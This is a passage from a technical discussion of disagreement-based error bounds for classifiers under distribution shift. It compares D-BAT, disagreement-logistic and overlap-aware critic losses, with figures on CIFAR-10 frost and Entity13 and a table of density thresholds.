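Both diagnoses can be right about the same critic, because one compares it with the worst critic in its class and the other with the discrepancy the bound needs. On CIFAR-10 images with added frost, a discrepancy of about 6 points was enough for the bound to hold. The disagreement logistic loss produced a critic with 15.5 points, much more than needed, but still far from the worst in its class, since the D-BAT loss produced one with 45.7. On Entity13, by contrast, the bound from the disagreement logistic loss was only 1.9 points above the true error. The overlap-aware method lowers the bound by 3 or 4 points on average, and a reduction of that size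 would have made this bound false.

The recommendations conflict for inputs that occur in both distributions but are somewhat more common in the target. The most damaging critic would disagree with ĥ on all of these inputs, but the older losses tend to make the critic agree on some. Marchant and colleagues want to correct this tendency, whereas the overlap-aware weights push the critic further towards agreement.

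Assuming a perfect domain classifier, the earlier calculation for unlimited data and unrestricted critics gives how many times denser the target must be than the source before the critic disagrees. The correct value is 1. The table includes two versions of the losses because Mishra and Liu print them with the scaling constants that Rosenfeld and Garg dropped.

| Loss | Original method | Overlap-aware weights |
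|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 1 | 1.6 |
| Ten classes, without the constants | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Ten classes, with the constants | 0.54 | 1.06 |

Without the constants, the original critic already disagrees too rarely, and the weights make it disagree even less. With the constants, it disagrees too often, even where the source is denser, and the weights happen to correct this almost exactly. So for ten classes, whether the constants are included determines whether the weights help or hinder the search for the most damaging critic. Real critics are linear and learn from finite samples, so these thresholds are only a guide.

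Marchant and colleagues suggest that inconsistent losses may explain the instability that Mishra and Liu reported. This can't explain the instability on the synthetic datasets, because they have two classes and the original loss is consistent with two classes. Marchant and colleagues also describe the overlap-aware loss as inconsistent. The table supports this even for two classes, but Mishra and Liu deliberately changed the loss to maximise Δ_out instead of the whole discrepancy, so it is fairer to judge the loss by whether it maximises Δ_out. It doesn't always do that either, because it also discounts disagreement on inputs outside O that are nearly as common in the source as in the target.

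The most useful missing evidence for the overlap-aware bound is a measurement of Δ_in(ĥ, y\*) on real shifts, using the benchmarks' target labels. If it were near zero or negative on almost all of them, that would be a good reason to discount disagreement in the overlap. The overlap-aware bound should also hold in more cases than the original bound with δ raised until the two are equally tight.

The extra discrepancy from the D-BAT loss prevented false bounds for domain-adversarial networks, but it has not yet been shown to do so for ordinarily trained networks on natural shifts. On the 17 unaltered targets with ordinarily trained networks, the bound was violated once with the D-BAT loss and never with the disagreement logistic loss. There is therefore little sign so far that the older critics were weak enough to make the bound false for these networks.

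One experiment could address both questions by training critics for the same networks with each loss, with and without the overlap weights, and reporting coverage and average distance for all four combinations. Marchant and colleagues cite the overlap-aware method but leave it out of their experiments, and it isn't clear that anyone has since compared the two methods directly.

Stavropoulos (November 2026) studies the related problem of choosing a classifier h whose disagreement with every candidate critic f in a class, measured on the target, is at most f's source error plus a small amount. Let g be the candidate with the smallest combined source and target error, λ. The target error of h is at most its disagreement with g on the target plus g's target error, so it is at most λ plus the small amount.

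Such a classifier doesn't always exist. In the earlier four-point example, the left-tilted and right-tilted classifiers both have zero source error but disagree on both target points. Any classifier must therefore disagree with at least one of them on at least half of the target points. The approach also works only when the classifier can still be chosen, so it doesn't help a hospital that wants a tighter bound for a classifier it already uses.
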